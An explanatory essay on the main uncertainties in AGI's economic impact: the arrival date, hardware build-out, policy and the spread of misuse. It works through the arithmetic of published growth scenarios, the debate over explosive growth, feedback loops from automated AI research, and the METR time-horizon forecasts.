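# Key uncertainties in the economic impact of AGI: arrival date, hardware build-out, government policy and the spread of misuse

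## AGI and the four uncertainties about its effects

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. No such system exists as of December 2026, but several large companies are trying to build one, and economists have begun to estimate how it would affect output, wages and jobs. Their estimates vary widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out three scenarios for the United States up to 2030. In the mildest, the economy in 2030 is 1.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI. In the most extreme, it is 32 percent larger and growing by 15 percent a year. A companion page, *What will our economic future look like?*, from Anthropic, the AI company whose institute published the paper, puts yearly output in these two scenarios at $34.1 trillion and $44.4 trillion,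 at 2025 prices.

The low figure is an estimate for AI that matters about as much as the internet did, not for AGI. So the $10 trillion gap combines disagreement about whether and when AGI will arrive with disagreement about what would follow if it did. It depends on four unknowns: when AGI arrives, how fast the world can build chips and data centres, what governments allow and use, and how fast dangerous abilities reach people who would misuse them. The questions are how much of the gap each unknown can account for and how much the effect of one depends on the others.

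### Which AGI?

The effects of AGI depend a good deal on how much work its definition covers. One illustration is the nurse Anthropic uses to explain its model, who checks on patients, draws blood, triages new arrivals, charts vital signs and orders supplies.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calls the point at which AI replaces software engineers the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the moment when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. If that had just happened, a nurse would get better records software, sooner and for less money, but her day would otherwise be the same. An economist would want to know how much the price of software limits the rest of the economy.

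A system that replaces AI researchers would change even less on the ward that month. A year or two later it might change far more, because it would speed up the work of building its successors. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, models this threshold in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The economic question is whether faster research keeps producing faster research or runs into a shortage of something else, such as chips.

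With AGI proper, the charting, the ordering, the care plans and the reasoning behind triage could all pass to machines. Someone would still have to bathe the patients. Whether the hospital could then treat many more people depends on how much of its work is of that kind. (The AI Futures Project sets its own bar for AGI higher, at the level of top human experts, and calls such a system Top-Expert-Dominating AI.)

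If robots could do the physical work, the nurse's whole job could be automated. Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, argued that AGI and robots will ultimately be able to perform any cognitive or physical task, "if we let them". Labour would then be reproducible, as machines already are, so an economy short of workers could build more. Korinek contrasted this with the industrial age, when capital could multiply but labour was the bottleneck.

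The forecast date for AGI can shift by decades depending on how AGI is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The RAND team interprets full automation as requiring businesses to deploy the machines as well as engineers to build them. RAND's own definition of AGI is looser than the one above because it requires machines to do only "most" economically valuable work.

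METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic on November 5, 2026. Benchmark scores for the company's models have risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR attributes most of the speedup to AI. Human researchers still direct the work. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders can't judge how long the acceleration might last. Later in November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. By early December, according to his *AI #197*, the US government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to encryption that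 can withstand quantum computers, after recent advances in cryptography. None of this amounts to AGI, because the definition requires breadth, and a system that can solve a famous mathematical problem can still be unable to do an office manager's job.

### The economic and technical terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and its growth rate is the percentage by which that value rises from one year to the next. AI could change the level of GDP without a lasting effect on its growth rate. If AI let every office finish its paperwork with a tenth less effort and then stopped improving, GDP would rise once and then grow at its old pace. A lasting change in the growth rate matters far more because growth compounds. An economy growing 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, and one growing 15 percent a year doubles in about five. Explosive growth,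 which means more than 30 percent a year, would double an economy in under three years.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. A country that invests heavily in data centres raises its GDP, since the building work and the servers' output both count, but it raises TFP only if it produces more with the same number of workers and machines. In 2026, an investment boom can therefore be mistaken for a productivity boom.

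The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, about 60 percent in the United States today. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, it falls to 45.2 percent. Without AI, the economy would be worth about $33.5 trillion in 2030, and 60 percent of that is $20.1 trillion. In the extreme scenario it would be worth $44.4 trillion, and 45.2 percent of that is also about $20.1 trillion. Workers as a group would therefore earn about what they would have earned without AI, and practically all of the extra output would go to the owners of capital.

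These results come from a task model, which describes the economy as many tasks, each done by either people or machines. In such a model, bathing patients is a bottleneck task. AI cannot do it and the hospital needs it done, so it limits what the hospital gains from automating its other tasks.

Developers use computing power, or compute, both to train AI models, which means building them from data, and to run the finished models, which is called inference. The compute available for inference limits how many copies of a model can work at once, so a country could train an AGI and still lack the chips to run many copies of it. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. When a frontier model runs only on servers that its developer controls, the developer can refuse a request or close an account. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers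 that training produces, and run the model without the developer's oversight. Once the developer has released the parameters, it cannot take them back.

### The four uncertainties

The arrival date is when a system first meets a stated AGI threshold. Businesses may not use that system widely until years later. The date affects output because gains take time to build up. An AGI that appeared in 2028, for example, would have two years to affect GDP in 2030. But the power grid, legal system and workforce would be less prepared for an early AGI, so its gains might be disappointing in the first years. The date also determines how long governments and companies have to prepare for security risks. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including heads of leading AI laboratories, expect AGI within one to four years, in which case it might arrive before much of the preparation that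 RAND recommends is complete.

The hardware build-out is the rate at which the world adds AI chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. It limits output through the price and supply of compute. If a system matched a good lawyer but cost more per hour, no firm would switch, and if it were cheap but chips were scarce, only the highest bidders would have it. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that better chips and more efficient software cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold every year. It adds that more advanced systems may need much more compute, which would reduce the saving. For security, hardware determines who can train a frontier model and how many copies each side of a conflict can run. The study gives cyber-defence as an example of a field where lower costs lead both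 attackers and defenders to use far more compute.

Government policy, the third unknown, covers what governments permit, restrict and use themselves. A government can hold back output by reserving decisions for licensed humans or limiting the training of new models, and it can raise output by approving power lines quickly or using AI in its own offices. Korinek's lecture lists laws and regulation among the barriers that could keep people in work after AGI, along with public trust and the time production takes to adjust. Policy also affects security, through rules about testing, access and release and through the government's own ability to use AI in defence. The aims of raising output and protecting security can conflict, because delaying a model that is too good at finding software flaws also delays its productive uses.

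The last uncertainty is the spread of misuse: how quickly a dangerous ability becomes available to people who want to do harm once a frontier model has shown it. The time between the ability's first appearance and its wide availability is the adaptation window, during which defenders can patch systems or stock vaccines. The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months, which gives a rough idea of the window's length. Misuse threatens security directly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. An attack that stops payments or closes hospitals would also reduce output, and output would fall further if companies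 and governments responded by tightening access for everybody. Korinek and colleagues leave catastrophic risks out of their model, so even the 32 percent figure assumes that no such catastrophe happens.

### Two meanings of diffusion

The word "diffusion" means different things in discussions of output and of misuse. Economists use it to mean adoption, the productive use of AI in businesses and public bodies. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, AI spreads through a task one instance at a time, so if lawyers review a million contracts and use AI on 200,000 of them, its diffusion across that task is 20 percent. In writing about security, diffusion usually means the spread of capabilities from a leading model to many actors, including malicious ones.

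Falling compute costs spread both the economic benefits of AI and its misuse. If costs fall fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, a workload that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They list recent feats of frontier systems that almost anyone could then repeat for a few dollars. One is translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, which would save a software company money. Another is finding nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, and drafting repairs. The people who maintain Linux could use this list of flaws to fix them, but anyone else could use it to break into computers.

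AI can spread to people who misuse it much faster than it is adopted for productive work. A hospital that adopts AI has to rewrite its procedures, satisfy its regulator and train its staff, and national output barely changes until thousands of hospitals have done the same. A criminal group doesn't need a regulator's approval, and a single competent group can do a lot of damage. Cheap and capable AI could therefore become a security problem years before its effects appear in productivity statistics. Because of this difference, it is useful to keep separate terms, "adoption" for productive use and "spread of capabilities" for the spread of AI to people who misuse it.

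### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and scenarios

The numbers in this debate are also of different kinds. A forecast states what someone expects to happen, usually as a median or a probability, and can later be checked against what happened. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected US GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year, compared with the 2.0 percent typical of official and private medium-run projections. The economists gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey.

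A conditional forecast states what someone expects if a particular thing happens first. The same survey asked what would follow from extremely rapid progress by 2030. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the respondents' forecasts of 3.5 percent yearly growth by 2050, with 55 percent of adults in the labour force. Readers can easily overlook the condition in such forecasts. The AI Futures Project's dates for AGI assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. The group admitted in August 2026 that it had earlier been unclear about this, and that some of its own forecasters had made a different assumption from the one its documents implied. Someone who expects governments to slow development would therefore expect AGI later than those dates.

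A scenario works out what a set of assumptions implies, without claiming how likely they are, so that people can compare different sets or prepare for an unwelcome one. Korinek and colleagues say that their scenarios "are not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) similarly sets out scenarios in words, including a "Take-Off" world of substantial growth, widespread job losses and neglected safety.

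The 15 percent and 3.5 percent growth figures both assume very capable AI, but they are not rival predictions, because only Korinek and colleagues' 15 percent also assumes rapid adoption. Karger's respondents had to judge for themselves how far businesses, laws and physical limits would allow AI to affect the economy, and they expected only a small part of the possible effect even by 2050. Karger and colleagues also attribute the disagreement among respondents mainly to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Differences between the scenarios for AI progress accounted for only 5.2 percent of the variance in the forecasts.

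The 5.2 percent figure is small partly because respondents expected so little extra growth even from rapid AI progress. If they are wrong about that, the pace of AI matters much more than the figure suggests. The survey also closed at the end of February 2026, before METR's findings and the autumn's run of proofs. Respondents might now put the odds of rapid progress far above 14 percent, in which case their unconditional forecast of 2.5 percent would have to rise. Their conditional forecast would not need to change, because it already assumes rapid progress and depends on how AI capability translates into economic output.

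## How AI capability becomes economic output

Economists usually get from what AI can do to what a country produces by multiplying four numbers. In the version that Korinek and colleagues use, the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is roughly

labour share × share of tasks AI affects × share of those tasks done with AI × gain per task.

Suppose a country produces $100 worth of goods and services. About $60 of that pays people for their work, and the other $40 goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software. In the paper's middle scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of the work by 2030, or $18. Firms use AI for 40 percent of that, or $7.20. The gain on each of those tasks is 45 percent, which saves about $3.24, so the country can produce roughly 3.2 percent more with the same workers and machines. The full calculation is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032.

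The 0.45 is a difference in natural logarithms, which means a firm using AI gets about 57 percent more of the task done for the same money, or pays about 36 percent less for the same amount. Multiplying by 0.45 treats the saving as 45 percent, which is too high when gains are this large. Korinek and colleagues therefore use the multiplication for intuition and solve the full model exactly, which gives 2.9 percent for the middle scenario.

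Adding up savings in this way relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small fall in the cost of one task raises overall productivity by the size of the fall times the task's share of total spending. A technology can therefore be extremely good at a task and hardly affect productivity if people spend little on that task.

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from the MIT Stone Center, explains that Daron Acemoglu and the team of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 but reached very different conclusions because they chose different inputs. Korinek and colleagues put Acemoglu's estimate slightly below their mildest scenario and Aghion and Bunel's close to their middle one.

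### The three scenarios

The inputs and results below are for the United States at the start of 2030. In the model, the economy grows 2 percent a year without AI, with a labour share of 60 percent and unemployment of 3.8 percent.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task (logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
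| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| TFP gain from the multiplication | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
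| Wage in all other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

None of the first three inputs more than triples between the modest and extreme scenarios, but their product rises twentyfold.

All three scenarios start from the same estimate that, in mid-2026, AI affected about 14 percent of tasks and firms used it for about 10 percent of those. With a gain per task of 0.35, AI would have raised TFP by about 0.3 percent so far. An effect that small would be hard to find in the national statistics. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs debatable.

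The gain per task is probably the hardest input to estimate. Korinek and colleagues took its current value from field trials and studies of leading firms. They also cite an estimate of 1.6, or about a fivefold improvement, based on people's conversations with Claude. Even the extreme scenario reaches only half of 1.6 by 2030. The estimate from conversations may be too high for work in general, because people choose which tasks to bring to Claude and still have to check what they get back.

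In this model, AGI would raise the share of tasks AI affects to its ceiling of 62.4 percent, the share of US workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs. The extreme scenario already assumes 50 percent, so the arrival of AGI would not by itself make that scenario much more extreme. Most of the effect would depend on how much firms used the system and how much cheaper it made each task. Scarce chips or restrictive laws would limit use. The model's multiplication does not include misuse.

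*$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* in Financial Express reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, cited the extreme scenario's $44 trillion economy at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in October 2026. Clark acknowledged that the figure sounded far-fetched and said it depended on AI models spreading through the economy in the coming year. That condition is demanding, because in the scenario firms go from using AI for 10 percent of the work it can affect to 60 percent in three and a half years.

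### From productivity to GDP, wages and jobs

In the middle scenario, TFP rises by about 3 percent and GDP by 8.3 percent. Most of the difference comes from new capital. When software takes over a task, somebody has to buy the computers that run it, and the person who did the task can do something else. By 2030, the country has 13.8 percent more capital than it would have without AI. Capital earns about 40 percent of national income, so the extra capital adds around 5 percentage points to GDP.

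A given cost saving raises total factor productivity by the same amount whether AI replaces workers or helps them. But replacement moves work to machines, which requires more investment and gives a larger share of income to the owners of capital. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than without AI.

The effects on workers depend on how easily they can change occupations. Demand falls for office workers and rises for workers such as builders and electricians, but a laid-off software engineer needs time to become an electrician. In the extreme scenario, an hour that a laid-off cognitive worker spends looking for other kinds of work is only 4 percent as effective as an hour spent looking for another cognitive job, compared with the usual 17 percent in American data.

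Korinek and colleagues also had to assume how fast pay adjusts. In their main version, half of the gap between the cognitive wage and its market-clearing level closes each year. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusted at once, cognitive wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay adjusted very slowly, cognitive wages would be slightly higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. GDP rises by between 29 and 37 percent in all these cases, so it is much less sensitive to this assumption than wages and unemployment are.

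The researchers also asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 for their expectations and fed the answers into the model. The median respondent expected AI to handle most cognitive tasks by 2030 but people to use it for only 40 percent of what it could do. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, almost the same as in the middle scenario. Opinions varied widely, and about 30 percent of respondents thought AI would save no time even on tasks suited to it.

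### What the model leaves out

The model has no robots, so AI affects only cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason. They also leave out policy responses, recessions, financial crises and catastrophes. Capable robots would make the gains larger, while most of the other omissions could make them smaller or temporarily eliminate them.

The model also leaves out current spending on data centres. Furman used a Federal Reserve model to estimate that this spending has raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Including the effect of higher share prices brings the total to 0.6 percent. That is small compared with the gain in the extreme scenario but more than a third of the gain in the modest one, and Furman warns that much of it could disappear if the stock market gains did.

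Anthropic reports that some economists who read a draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. That criticism matters most for the years after 2030, when the case for explosive growth would be tested.

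### The case for explosive growth

Several people in the AI industry expect growth far above anything on record. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has written of 30 percent or more. The argument for such rates has four premises, each about the removal of something that keeps growth slow today.

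The first is that machines can substitute for people in nearly all tasks. They can't yet, so adding machines brings diminishing returns. In a standard textbook economy with a labour share of 60 percent, doubling the machines and buildings while keeping the same workers raises output by only about 32 percent. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines and buildings would double output.

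The second is that a society can accumulate machines. Raising and educating a worker takes about two decades, but a factory can build another server whenever somebody pays for it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that fully automating production would have dramatic effects even without automated research, because machines could then make more machines.

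Growth also depends on how much of the output people reinvest and how quickly a machine earns back its cost, which enthusiasts sometimes overlook. Korinek and colleagues assume that the country has $3.50 of capital for every dollar of yearly output and that 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. If machines did all the work but each dollar of capital produced no more than it does now, and the country invested a quarter of its output, the economy would grow by 0.25 ÷ 3.5 − 0.05, or about 2 percent a year, roughly its current rate. To grow 30 percent a year at the same rate of investment, the country would need machines that produced $1.40 a year for every dollar they cost, compared with about 29 cents today.

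Full automation makes very fast growth possible, but the speed depends on how cheap the machines are relative to the value of the work they do. A server that did the work of a well-paid lawyer might earn back its price within months, at least until there were so many such servers that legal work became cheap. Chips also become obsolete much faster than buildings, so they have to earn back their price sooner.

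The economist Pascual Restrepo reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 paper, *We Won't Be Missed*. In Restrepo's model, AGI makes it possible to do all economically valuable work with compute. Once the economy has automated every task that growth depends on, output rises in proportion to compute, so the economy expands as fast as people add chips and make better use of them. The growth rate could be high but would not keep rising by itself. Economists call it a "singularity" when a model's growth rate does keep rising until output becomes infinite at a finite date.

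A singularity requires the last premise, that machines do research as well. Unlike a machine, an idea can be used by everyone at once. If a country doubles its machines and they also discover better methods, output more than doubles, and the country can then build still more machines and do more research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) call this a revival of increasing returns to scale. In the distant past, more output fed more people, who had more ideas. That loop weakened when richer families started having fewer children, and AI workers could restore it. Erdil and Besiroglu also expect growth from how quickly the AI workforce could expand, and from the jump in output if a lot of automation happened within a few years.

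Tom Cunningham's compendium *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) includes simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines automate all work within 20 years. Growth rises to about 18 percent a year, and wages fall by about 85 percent because labour stops being scarce. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, growth models often predict explosive growth by default once AI can do most or all of the work.

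Moll and Imas agree that a growth explosion is possible in theory, and note that even an undergraduate textbook model produces one with unremarkable-looking numbers. But they question whether the premises will hold in practice. The most important objection concerns tasks that machines can't do.

### Bottleneck tasks

Chad Jones, who also worked on the Anthropic paper, objects in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. Computers became superb at arithmetic, but people still had to do the tasks that arithmetic couldn't, which Jones calls "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that anyone told in 1970 about the coming fall in the price of computing might reasonably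 have expected a boom, but the American economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

Figures in the Anthropic model illustrate how much bottlenecks could matter. About 62 percent of workers do cognitive jobs. If AI made all that work free and everyone who had done it moved into the remaining jobs, such as construction, cleaning and repair, those jobs would have about 2.7 times as many workers. If every unit of output needed a fixed amount of their work, output could rise at most 2.7-fold, however much AI's thinking improved and even with enough machines and buildings for everyone.

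Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, because people can often use more of one input and less of another. Economists measure how easily they can do this with the elasticity of substitution, and much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about its value. At zero, the proportions are fixed. At 1 or above, free cognitive work would remove the limit. Estimates based on occupations range from below 1 to above it. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, and under their equations the same thought experiment raises output about sevenfold in the long run, once capital has caught up. Jones and Christopher Tonetti use a lower value, which makes the bottlenecks tighter.

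A limit on the level of output doesn't rule out explosive growth for a few years, though. A 2.7-fold rise in output would mean growth of about 3.3 percent a year if it took 30 years, but about 22 percent a year if it took five, with growth slowing only afterwards. Bottleneck tasks limit how much cognitive automation can raise output, and the speed of adoption determines how quickly output approaches that limit.

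Critics also question how much the past can tell us about AGI. Jones and Tonetti estimate how much of past growth came from automation. The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* calls that a reasonable exercise but says there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model, so optimists are unlikely to change their minds. Earlier machines could do one job and left the next one to people, whereas an AGI could also do most of the new cognitive work that automation created and help design robots for the rest. Jones allows for this, writing that it is distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, though weak links will slow the acceleration.

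### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that they say must all hold for economic growth to reach double digits within the next 10 to 15 years. They describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think its capabilities are already exploding, but they doubt that this will turn into GDP so quickly.

Large gains in national output start with automation that is fast and reaches the whole economy. A software company that doubles its output every year does little for national growth if hospitals, builders and schools carry on as before.

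Moll and Imas's next condition is that people keep spending heavily on what machines produce. When a product gets very cheap, people tend to spend less of their income on it and more on things that are still expensive. If AI made legal advice almost free, a family might spend the savings on a house or on care for a grandparent, which are much less automated. Their examples of things that stay expensive are messy jobs, goods that people value for the human contact, and scarce physical inputs. This is the demand side of the bottleneck problem, and I think it is their strongest objection, because the problem grows as AI makes more products cheap.

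Somebody also has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to produce it. In the extreme scenario, nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher than without AI. Growth could continue if those owners built more data centres and factories, as in the argument for explosive growth, but it could stall if they saw too few customers to justify the investment.

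Moll and Imas also assume that no AI-driven cyber incidents destroy a lot of value. Finally, they assume that AI automates research and development and that technology then improves explosively.

It isn't clear that double-digit growth requires all five items on Moll and Imas's list. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year although ordinary research speeds up only slightly. Korinek and colleagues count the benefits of AI improving itself in the gain per task, so this isn't a clean counterexample. But the calculation with free cognitive work also gives a few years of very high growth without any faster research. The list is more convincing as a description of what sustained double-digit growth would need.

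They advise people to estimate how rich a country will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. Growth of 4.7 percent a year would make a country twice as rich in 15 years, while 16.6 percent would make it ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. A tenfold gain is larger than either the 2.7-fold or the sevenfold gain from free cognitive work, so 16.6 percent growth could hardly last 15 years without robots to do the physical work too.

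Moll and Imas think annual growth of 4 to 5 percent is a much more reasonable baseline, although they say they are not making a forecast. Other cautious estimates are lower. The economist Gad Levanon expects 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). Even these sceptical estimates amount to a sustained boom. Moll and Imas's baseline would be more than double the normal American rate, and growth in 1999, the fastest year of the dot-com boom, was 4.7 percent.

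In August 2026, Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). MacAskill's side wins if real US GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. The bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't count. Under the extreme scenario, growth in the year to 2030 would be enough for MacAskill's side to win.

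Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) points out that the odds imply a 20 percent chance of such growth. The blog's author would side with Moll. People on the fast-growth side only need to think the chance is somewhat better than one in five, so the bet doesn't show that they expect 15 percent growth. They might want better odds than their beliefs alone would suggest, since they would collect the money in a world where everyone was getting richer and an extra dollar mattered less.

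### Replies from those who expect faster growth

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, and the pace of automation. They concluded that none of them decisively rules it out. This is a fairly weak claim, since Moll's side could still be more likely to be right.

Another reply is that partial automation may be enough for explosive growth. *AI and explosive growth redux*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that annual growth in its GATE simulation can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The researchers who built the model had expected explosive growth but were surprised by how quickly it arrived. Their surprise could mean either that intuition is a poor guide or that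 the model leaves something out.

Others argue that GDP is the wrong thing to watch. Statisticians weight each product by what people spend on it, so once something becomes very cheap, further improvements barely count. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell goes further, arguing that GDP growth is a poor guide to how prosperous people would be in different technological futures. He argues that, given two such futures chosen at random, we should often prefer the one with slower growth. Moll and Imas also accept that GDP may miss some of the benefits of AI. If Trammell is right, the sceptics could win their bet even if AI transforms the world.

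### Automated research

In the Anthropic model, faster research adds almost nothing by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. But *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which automated research leads to a singularity within six years. Korinek is an author of both papers, so the difference can't come from rival schools of economics.

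In the Anthropic model, the country spends a fixed share of GDP on research, so if AI makes GDP 32 percent larger, the research budget grows by 32 percent too. The growth rate of ideas is proportional to that budget, but it falls steeply as the stock of ideas grows, because the easy discoveries come first. Korinek and colleagues take the size of this effect from estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. These imply that when the stock of ideas is 10 percent larger, it takes about 31 percent more resources to keep ideas growing at the same rate.

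The extra money raises growth in the stock of ideas from 1.67 percent a year to about 2 percent. That gain is worthwhile, but it takes decades to add up. If the bigger budget lasted forever, the stock of ideas would end up about 10 percent higher, but four years of extra spending would produce very little of that increase.

The model also assumes that researchers' discoveries make people more productive but don't make AI better at any task or let it do new ones. Korinek and colleagues instead add improvements in AI to the scenario by hand, through the gain per task. They say their small research effect is probably a lower bound.

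Davidson and colleagues model an economy with several research sectors that help one another, so that better software speeds up work on chips and better chips speed up work on software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the simulation that reaches a singularity within six years, AI automates all software research but only 5 percent of work in other sectors. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

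A loop can sustain itself if doubling research effort makes AI researchers at least twice as productive, because that amounts to another doubling of effort. If productivity less than doubles, each round is weaker than the last and the loop fades out. The estimates behind the Anthropic model imply that doubling research effort produces only about a third of a doubling in the economy's general stock of ideas. The return may be much higher in software, and Davidson and colleagues' network can sustain itself even if no single sector does so alone.

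Explosive growth may require surprisingly little automation. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold at 13 percent of tasks if automation is equal across all sectors. In the Anthropic paper's extreme scenario, AI takes over about 27 percent of labour tasks by 2030, compared with about 9 percent in the middle one. If research sectors automated at the same pace as the rest, the extreme scenario would be well past the threshold, and its economy would keep accelerating after 2030. But an economy only just past the threshold could take a very long time to speed up noticeably.

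Some researchers think the loop is weaker than these models imply. The usual assumption is that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because researchers can share out a problem only if it divides into useful pieces that they can solve at the same time and then recombine. A million AI researchers might spend much of their time repeating one another's work or waiting for the same experiment to finish. The paper still argues that automated research would probably produce a technological explosion, but that it might come later.

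Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, breaks the problem down much as the TFP formula does. AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how tight the remaining bottlenecks are. A programmer can test an idea within minutes, while a cancer researcher may wait years for a clinical trial. Software should therefore speed up first, and medicine may not follow at the same pace.

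*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) distinguishes two ways in which AI progress feeds back into AI research. Greater capability lets AI do more of the research tasks. Greater efficiency lets each chip do more of the work AI can already do, which is like hiring more researchers of the same kind. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans become the bottleneck. For example, a company that made its models ten times cheaper to run could still have to wait for people to choose the experiments.

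The speedup that METR measured at Anthropic suggests that some version of the loop already exists. The redacted analysis of bottlenecks might have shown whether that speedup is a one-time gain or one that keeps growing.

The threshold at which acceleration sustains itself is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists as future work both estimating this threshold when higher output also funds more research and measuring the return to research when the economy is not growing steadily. Economists estimated diminishing returns from decades in which the number of researchers rose by a few percent a year. AI could multiply the number within a year or two, and nobody has data on the effect of such a rapid increase.

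## When AGI arrives

Nobody can measure the distance to AGI directly, so forecasters choose something they can measure, such as the length of tasks AI can complete, decide what value would mark a milestone, and estimate when the trend will reach it. Most forecast milestones inside AI companies, such as the automation of coding, because they expect AGI to follow soon afterwards if automated research speeds up further AI research. These forecasts can be wrong because the trend changes or because reaching the chosen value doesn't mean the milestone has been reached.

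### The length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known trend comes from METR. Its researchers measured how long skilled people take to finish a range of software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and found the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the model's time horizon, and a stricter version uses 80 percent. Measuring in human working time puts very different models on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR pooled three sets of tasks, ranging from 66 small steps that take a developer 1 to 30 seconds up to research problems that can occupy an expert for a full day.

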